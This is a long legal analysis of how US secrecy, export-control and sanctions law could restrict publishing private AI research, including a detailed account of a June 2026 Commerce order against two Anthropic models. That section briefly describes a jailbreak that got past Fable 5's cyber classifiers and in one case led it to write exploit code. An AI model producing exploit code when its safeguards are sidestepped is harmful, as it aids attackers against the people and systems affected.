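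Under the Act, once the office has found that an invention would otherwise deserve a patent, the applicant can ask the agency behind the order for compensation for the damage. If they can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. But lost sales are hard to prove for a product that no customer has been allowed to see. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

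According to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. Most orders concern work with a government connection. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, although 76 orders did over the previous four years. There is less evidence for fiscal 2025. *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of patent law, gives a total of 6,543, including 18 new orders on private inventors. Breaking Silence Press, which campaigns for reform, gives the same total. It also says that AI patents are now entering the system, but this can't be confirmed from the FAS figures, which are broken down by agency and type of order.

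### Two orders from 1978

The Invention Secrecy Act can affect people who have no reason to expect it. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device in 1977. The following April he received a secrecy order, which threatened him with prison if he discussed his invention. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order in June.

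Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received an order the same month. They had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios and hoped to sell it to the public. They too went to the press, but officials did not relent until October. The NSA was behind both orders.

Publicity seems to have helped these inventors more than any legal procedure did. No judge ruled on either order, so the cases set no precedent on whether the government may silence a private inventor with such an order. Nestor argues that some orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, particularly because the government did not originate the information, but accepts that the Act as a whole may survive a constitutional challenge. Private inventors receive few orders and rarely challenge them, so courts have had few chances to decide the question.

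The Act also has a large gap. The NSA's director acknowledged in 1979 that if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The gap has arguably grown since. US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing their own work, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened the kinds of disclosure this covers. But inventors who publish first can lose patent rights in countries with stricter rules. Filing abroad first does not avoid the review, because an invention made in the United States generally needs a US license before it can be filed in another country within the first six months.

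### Research outside all three laws

Most private AI research falls outside these laws. If a company develops a training method with its own money, files no patent application and gives no agency control over the method, officials have no general power to declare it secret. The same is true of source code, weights and mathematical results, including a new attack on encryption, unless the content is nuclear. Congress covered private information in the Atomic Energy Act but has not done so for AI, although Mark and Scher see that Act as a precedent for a future statute.

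In the running example, officials cannot classify the paper, the code or the weights, because the work is private and has nothing to do with nuclear technology. If the company applied for a patent on the training method before publishing, however, a secrecy order could block the paper and the code. Its effect on the weights is less certain, since they may not reveal how the method works.

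## When publishing counts as exporting under US law

Export controls can apply when an item leaves the United States or reaches a foreign national inside the country, regardless of who owns the information or who paid for it. They can therefore cover private research that the secrecy laws do not. Posting a paper on a public website makes it available almost everywhere, but in most cases the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot veto publication, because its own regulations exclude published material.

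### The tests in the EAR

Information comes under the EAR only if it is "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Just Security explains that the definition depends on what the information is for, so an AI model's output can qualify just as an engineer's notes can. A paper on how to train a model is probably technology, since a reader could use it to develop software, but an essay on the politics of AI is not. Computer programs come under the EAR separately, as "software".

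BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, makes everything in the United States and everything of US origin abroad "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies. But not everything subject to the EAR needs a license. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines the countries for which an exporter needs a license. Unlisted items are labeled EAR99. A company can usually export them without a license, unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or are meant for a forbidden use, such as certain military-intelligence work in China or Russia. Most AI research seems to be EAR99.

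Under section 734.13, an ordinary export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes an email or a download. Releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign national inside the country is a deemed export. According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen through conversation, or when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, so a talk at a whiteboard can be an export. The rule exempts permanent residents and "protected individuals", who include refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

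The exclusions are the best place to start, because an excluded item is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so its export classification and the reader's nationality do not matter. The exclusions cover published material, fundamental research, teaching in a university's catalog courses, and the contents of published patents. They do not cover a patent application under a secrecy order.

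### Published material

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists several ways to do this, including open conferences, libraries and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". The definition doesn't depend on whether the publisher is a university or a company, or on whether the material is dangerous, and it doesn't require prior approval.

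The wording may leave a gap. It excludes material that someone "has" made public, but the upload that makes material public also sends it abroad, so an official could argue that the upload is an export of something not yet published. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) addressed this in official questions and answers, which stated that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". That text is no longer part of the regulations, though nothing in the current section suggests that BIS meant to reverse it. The current section does allow authors to send a manuscript to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers" if they intend it to become public once a journal accepts it.

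The words about further dissemination matter most for model weights. A developer that gives its weights only to people who fill in a form and promise not to pass on copies has not published them in this sense, however many people receive them. Many open-weight licenses allow copying but forbid certain uses, such as building weapons. Weights released under these licenses probably still count as published, because the licenses restrict use, not sharing, but the text doesn't address them.

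BIS can also narrow the exclusion by amending its own regulations. Since 2020, computer files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer have remained subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights above a certain size. That would raise First Amendment questions, but nothing in the EAR obviously prevents it.

### Research by companies

Before publication, researchers rely mainly on section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion. It covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are intended for publication. Research is fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", and the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

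This resembles the policy in NSDD-189, but it isn't limited to federally funded research or to universities. One of its notes refers expressly to a "researcher, institution or company", so a corporate laboratory that routinely publishes its work can qualify. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

A company can lose the exclusion in several ways:

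- It decides to keep the results as a trade secret. They become subject to the EAR from that decision on, even if nobody outside the company has seen them.
- It accepts a sponsor's right to block publication. The exclusion comes back once the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.
- It gives the results only to chosen partners. A model that five foreign firms receive under confidentiality agreements is neither published nor intended for publication, so sending it to them is an export.

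Research can go through some kinds of review before publication without losing the exclusion. A sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied, and a company may delay publication briefly to protect patent rights. If researchers voluntarily show their work to the US government, it counts as intended for publication when they release it "consistent with the prepublication review and any resulting controls". A company therefore doesn't lose the exclusion by letting an agency read a draft, but it may if it then ignores what the agency decides.

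The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything used to produce them. If a chip maker gives a laboratory confidential design data that are on the control list, the laboratory may need a license to show the data to a foreign researcher, even if the project's results will be published openly.

### Encryption software

Encryption software is the main case in which publication alone doesn't remove software from the EAR. Published software under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption programs, must also meet another condition. The rules explicitly treat posting such code on a website that people abroad can reach as an export, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against foreign downloads. A printed book containing the same code is exempt.

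Since 2021, developers who publish encryption source code have had to email its web address to BIS and the NSA only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The special treatment of encryption is left over from disputes in the 1990s, when researchers went to court over the right to post encryption code.

The exception covers software, not technology. A published paper that describes a new attack on a cipher is outside the EAR, but a program that carries out the attack may be covered, because the entries for encryption products also include tools for breaking encryption.

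### The ITAR and *Stagg*

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter but cover much less. They apply to the 21 categories of the US Munitions List, such as firearms and spacecraft, and to the "technical data" needed to design, build or repair the listed items. A general method for training neural networks is not on the list, but a model built to guide a particular missile might well be.

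The ITAR do not control information "in the public domain", which they define by a list of routes including bookstores, subscriptions, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The list does not include posting on the internet. Public release "in any form" counts only after the responsible agency has approved it. Research qualifies only if it takes place at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", so a company's laboratory cannot use this exclusion for work that would be exempt at a university. The rule is now numbered 120.34, but older cases call it 120.11.

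In 2015 the State Department proposed amending its export regulations to exclude technical data from the public domain if someone had released them without authorization. It never adopted the amendment, but said this was already the law. Stagg, a law firm that specializes in export controls, wanted to give talks using examples from published books and sued over the risk of prosecution.

Judge Leval, writing for the Second Circuit in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), rejected the department's reading. The court found nothing in the ITAR suggesting that information needs "prior government authorization" before it can count as public. The firm could therefore republish and combine material from bookstores and libraries without a license, as long as it didn't change the technical content. Since the firm didn't need a license for what it planned to do, the court dismissed its constitutional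 claims as moot.

The decision helps people who repeat published information much more than people who want to publish something new. Earlier in the case, the trial judge had refused to let people release privately generated technical data without a license, citing "very serious adverse impacts on the national security". The appeals court did not decide whether such a license requirement is a lawful prior restraint. It also declined to decide which internet sources count as public, because the firm's complaint mentioned only bookstores and libraries. A company that wants to publish its own military data therefore has little legal protection. The department may refuse a license whenever it considers refusal "otherwise advisable", and the ITAR exclude its licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

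### Control number 4E091

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as ECCN 4E091. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology, so BIS evidently regarded weights as technology rather than software. The entry covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* put the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Developers would have needed authorization to send such weights to many countries, though an exception covered many companies based on where they were headquartered. The rule also applied to some weights that companies abroad had trained on advanced chips made with US technology.

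The entry excluded the weights "of any AI model that has been 'published'" under section 734.7. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for this, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this and two other exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". That is a little overstated, because a developer could still have needed a license to copy secret weights to its own data center abroad. Oddly, though, a company might have needed permission to give its weights to one foreign customer but not to give them to everyone.

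The control never had much practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some accounts, including the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, instead treat the May 2025 press release as the repeal.

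### What controls weights now

No entry on the control list now appears to name model weights. A developer that keeps its weights private must still follow the rules for EAR99 items, so it cannot, for example, send the weights to a blacklisted company.

BIS can also act quickly against unpublished weights. It can assign temporary control numbers to items whose classification it has not yet settled, or send an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) described that order as novel because Commerce seemed to be controlling the model itself, not its weights or source code.

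The rules are hard to apply when a letter requiring a license to export a model's weights arrives the day before their planned release. The weights are still private, so they are subject to the EAR. The company could argue that posting the weights makes them published and so takes them outside the regulations. The text seems to favor the company, since section 734.7 has no exception for items named in a letter. But no court appears to have decided the question, and the company would risk prosecution by posting the weights.

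Requiring a developer to get a license achieves very little once the model's weights are public. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at that point, but argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

The government could restrict computing power, since running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips. The rule that removed 4E091 also added a license requirement for advanced chips that an exporter knows will go into a data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older data-center model. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the chip rules by renting computing power in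 third countries. Such a rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to offer a published American model to millions of customers, but it wouldn't stop a small group from running the same model on a single server.

Officials can also act against particular companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign recipients. A listing restricts what Americans may send to a company, but it does not by itself stop them from downloading weights the company has published.

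### Penalties

A willful violation of the EAR can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum, which rises with inflation, was $374,474 in 2025. It would probably be the limit for a free release, because it has no price, although BIS might count several violations in one release. The agency can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a large AI developer far more than the fine.

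The criminal maximums under the ITAR are the same. The civil maximum was $1,183,736 when the Second Circuit decided *Stagg* and had risen to about $1.27 million by 2025.

### The running example

None of the company's three items has an obvious military purpose, so the EAR apply and not the ITAR.

| Test | Paper | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or software? | Technology | Software | Probably technology |
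| On the control list? | Apparently not | Only if it has encryption functions | Apparently not since November 2026 |
| Does posting it send it abroad? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded once public? | Yes | Yes, with a possible extra condition for encryption | Yes, if people may freely pass on copies |

The company can therefore publish all three without an export license, unless BIS sends it a letter first. The model took 2×10^26 operations to train, twice the threshold in the 2025 rule. Even that rule would have let the company publish the weights, though the company might have needed a license to send them privately to a customer abroad.

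In the months before release, the company may send drafts to the paper's two foreign authors, because section 734.7 protects manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors. The section also covers algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", which probably includes the source code and less clearly the weights. For the code and weights, the company would do better to rely on the fundamental research exclusion, which applies if it meant to publish from the start. If it first treated the method as a trade secret, it made a deemed export each time it explained the method to either author. It probably didn't need a license for that either, since the method seems to be EAR99, but it should check both authors' citizenship and whether either is on a restricted list. A dated record of the decision to publish would help if BIS ever asked.

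## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models. It was the first time the US government had used export control law to stop access to an AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

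### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in a cyberdefense program called Project Glasswing could use it.

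Security researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice," Lutnick wrote, "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and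 civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the license requirement for Mythos at a list of approved organizations, and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable remained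 unavailable. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, though Rasser and some others give June 30 as the date of its return.

### What Amazon found

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. The government has not published its evidence about this one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein reports that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

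Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

By June 30 Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report and updated its account to say that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

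The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on this narrow point, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing the company, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government can control a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do, or simply because it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters only under the first approach, and officials may have had the second in mind. Hoefer takes the second seriously too, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.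 Anthropic says officials never raised this.

### The letter and its two legal bases

BIS usually sends is-informed letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used them fairly often to tell American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that they need a license to supply a specific company in China. The letters are private, and BIS often follows them with a published rule. The Anthropic letter was unusually broad, because it named no customers and applied to nearly every foreigner in the world.

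Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One, 15 CFR 744.22 in the EAR, lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

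Section 744.22 is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. A Canadian programmer who uses Fable to write legal software has no evident connection to Chinese military intelligence, yet Anthropic needed a license to serve that programmer. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick also did not identify any military-intelligence use for the models. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported capabilities. That would justify a license requirement for users in China. Officials could argue for extending it to everyone else because a user in Toronto might share an account with someone in Beijing, but the published parts of the letter do not include that argument.

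The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It seems a better fit because it doesn't depend on a list of countries, but Congress required a process for deciding which technologies qualify. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues, together two Democrats and two Republicans, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice steps.

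BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not require one. He is probably right about letters under section 744.22, but it is less clear that Commerce could treat the models as an emerging technology without the process in section 4817. Kessler also denied that Commerce had acted on the basis of a phone call, and said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing center.

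### Whether letting someone prompt a model is an export

Commerce can use either provision only if Anthropic exports or transfers something. When a foreign user types a question into Fable, the model runs on a server and only the answer reaches the user. Commerce treated this as a release of the model itself.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that BIS's earlier positions suggest using Fable is not a deemed export. The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The essay also compares Fable to object code. Giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to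 the source code with a lot of effort.

Cloud services are an even closer comparison. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that foreigners who use software over the internet do not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred to them. Mayer Brown noted in June that companies rely widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website.

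The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities even though the weights never leave the server. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that distillation is like reverse engineering object code, and that the mere possibility of it can't make every use a release. The comparison is imperfect because distillation is evidently practical enough to worry Anthropic. Still, the risk seems a much better reason to limit bulk querying than to stop a single user from asking a question.

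Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the model's dangerous answers are the export. The EAR cover some tools for cyberattacks, so a model's instructions for building one might count as technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so the government would not have to show that access to the model is a release.

This theory may also avoid the cloud opinions. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes BIS's position as covering users who could not download the software and did not otherwise receive any code or controlled technology. A model that writes attack code on request does give its users code, unlike an online spreadsheet.

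Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than any particular kind of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. A ban on all answers, including help with a legal brief, makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, and that was the point in dispute. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the ban as a precaution, on the grounds that officials who fear a harmful export should stop it first and settle the technical facts later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that access to a model is an export.

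The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This looks doubtful. Millions of people could use Fable, but none could copy it or pass it on, so Anthropic had not published it in the EAR's sense.

The order therefore seems to have gone further than the EAR allow, at least for ordinary customers. A narrower letter about specified outputs would have been easier to defend.

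### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if that use poses a serious national security risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from the bill that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is fair, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

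The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS has separately restricted rented computing power through its November rule, which requires licenses for chips going into certain data centers. Wiley reads that rule as narrowing BIS's old position on remote access but not entirely overturning it. BIS does not appear to have made the theory behind the Anthropic letter a general rule.

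### The Legion lawsuit

Companies have few ways to challenge an export order in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must invite public comment before they adopt a rule, and courts can set aside arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from both provisions, in 50 U.S.C. 4821. Anthropic's tests of other models would ordinarily have been good evidence that the order was arbitrary, but under the exemption a judge might never have considered them. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers, though judges seldom accept the second argument when an agency has this kind of exemption.

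Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, complied with the order and negotiated. But on June 23 one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada.

Rasser quotes Legion's argument that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine and also claimed that the models' output falls under IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Because a customer has to show that the government caused its loss, Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" to cut off its access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

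Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question. The next challenge may also end without a ruling if BIS withdraws its order within a few weeks. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate in time, but the plaintiff has to keep pursuing the case.

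### What the order means for researchers

A laboratory's foreign staff can lose access to a model overnight. Anthropic's foreign staff were subject to the license requirement for Mythos for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The government's legal position is stronger for staff than for customers. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that an engineer who works directly with the weights receives the technology. A judge might therefore reject the ban on foreign customers but leave part of the ban on foreign staff in place.

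Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic to publish papers. But when the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials its reports on misuse "in advance of publication", as well as early access to some models. This promise does not let the government block publication, but it is a step toward prepublication review. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick warned the controls could return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments.

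In July, Kessler told the House that any company tempted to bypass the process in the June executive order now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. This fairly plain threat is better evidence for Conner's view that the testing framework is voluntary in name only than the timing of the Anthropic letter is.

BIS could send the company in the running example a similar letter at any time before publication, and the company's two foreign authors might have to stop using the weights that day. The company could reply that an is-informed letter applies only to items subject to the EAR, and that its work is not subject to the EAR because of the fundamental research exclusion. If it offered the model as a paid service instead, it would face the theory that Commerce used against Anthropic, which no court has ruled on.

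## Emergency economic powers and the exception for informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions. A president can use it within hours, without first putting an item on a control list. But it covers only dealings that involve a foreign interest, and since 1988 it has exempted publications and similar materials.

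### A foreign threat and a foreign interest

Before using IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. *International Emergency Economic Powers*, in the United States Code, requires a new declaration for each new threat. Judges almost never question whether an emergency is genuine, so they would probably accept a declaration over foreign theft of American AI.

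The president can then regulate or prohibit many dealings, including transfers and exports, but only for property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting programs. It usually names people and organizations that Americans may not do business with and whose assets they must freeze. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

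A purely domestic publication is hard to fit into this scheme. When a company in Ohio posts its own paper on its own website, no foreigner owns the paper, pays for it or has any claim to it. Officials could argue that a foreigner who downloads a model's weights under an open license acquires a right to use them, and that this right is an interest. Courts have sometimes accepted weak connections. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit let OFAC freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because the charity held them for the benefit of people abroad. But a downloader acquires the right to use the weights only after they are published, so that right is an awkward reason for forbidding publication.

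Whatever the government restricts must also be property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered Tornado Cash, software that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. OFAC had sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it to launder stolen money. The developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove some of its programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list the following March.

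Published weights are similar in that the developer can't recall the copies. Before release, though, the developer completely controls the weights and can sell or delete them. *Van Loon* would therefore help someone who passes on weights already in circulation more than it would help a company about to release its own.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order considers whether officials could have used IEEPA instead of export controls. The idea is plausible, since OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The essay still finds IEEPA the weaker basis, partly because OFAC has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. An emergency that presidents have already declared over information technology also targeted imports from foreign adversaries, not American exports.

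### The text of the exception

Congress added the informational materials exception in 1988, after customs officers seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. The exception is also called the Berman Amendment, after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman of California. The Treasury interpreted it narrowly. When ABC wanted to pay Cuba for the right to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, OFAC refused a license, and a federal judge upheld the refusal.

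In 1994 Congress widened the exception under the heading "Free Trade in Ideas". The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. Conf. Rep. 103-482* (1994) states that the president should not restrict exchanges with other countries for informational or educational purposes. Since then, IEEPA has given the president no authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export, commercial or not, of "any information or informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The examples include publications, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. A separate clause protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

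The exception does not protect exports that violate the espionage laws. It also does not protect material "otherwise controlled for export" under the Export Administration Act of 1979, through either national security controls or foreign policy controls that promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Congress repealed most of that Act in a 2018 law, but the *War and National Defense* title of the United States Code still cites its provisions, now numbered sections 4604 and 4605. A company could argue that this second limit no longer covers anything. A court would more likely apply it to equivalent controls under the 2018 law, since Congress gave no sign that it meant to widen the exception.

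Under OFAC's regulations, the IEEPA exemption for informational materials excludes items that became export-controlled after 1994 as well as those already controlled then. If BIS put model weights back on its control list, weights that had been exempt might therefore lose the exemption.

OFAC has added a limit that is not in the statute. Its regulations protect only materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. They do not protect "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement", or business consulting. OFAC is concerned that an American could otherwise do commissioned work for a sanctioned customer and call the result informational material.

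In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit accepted OFAC's position that the exception covers only materials that are already complete at the time of the transaction. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer in Pennsylvania, had marketed software for planning chemical production to Iranian companies. The court upheld his conviction, partly by deferring to OFAC's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has since ended the rule that required such deference, so another court might disagree. Under OFAC's reading, a developer could defend supplying a finished set of weights much more easily than promising to adapt a model to a foreign customer's needs.

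### Editing papers from Iran

The limit on unfinished work affected the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many leading computing journals. The society had stopped editing papers by authors in Iran and asked OFAC what it could do. OFAC replied in September 2003 that reordering paragraphs, correcting grammar or replacing badly chosen words could count as a forbidden enhancement. Staff at an American journal therefore risked breaking the law if they corrected the English in an Iranian engineer's paper, even though the journal was allowed to print it.

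OFAC changed its position in April 2004 and told the IEEE that its peer review and editing needed no license. The reply did not settle whether Americans could co-write with an author in an embargoed country. Several groups of publishers and writers sued that autumn, as did Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian Nobel Peace Prize winner who wanted to publish her memoirs in the United States.

In December 2004 OFAC issued a general license, a standing permission that people can use without applying. It allows the ordinary work of publishing with authors in Iran, including collaborating on a manuscript. It excludes dealings with the Iranian government but does not treat academic and research institutions as part of that government. The suits ended without a ruling on whether OFAC could restrict unfinished work. Much scientific collaboration with Iran therefore depends on a permission that OFAC could withdraw.

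### The 2020 TikTok rulings

In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner. The Commerce Department then listed the dealings it would prohibit, such as offering the app in American app stores and hosting its data. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos.

Two federal judges rejected this argument. In *Marland v. Trump*, three people who earned money from their TikTok videos persuaded Judge Wendy Beetlestone to block the restrictions that would have shut the app down. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban and later the remaining restrictions. Both judges reasoned that the restrictions would keep Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad and so regulated informational materials at least "indirectly". Nichols also rejected the government's use of the espionage carve-out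 because very little of what people post on TikTok is a defense secret.

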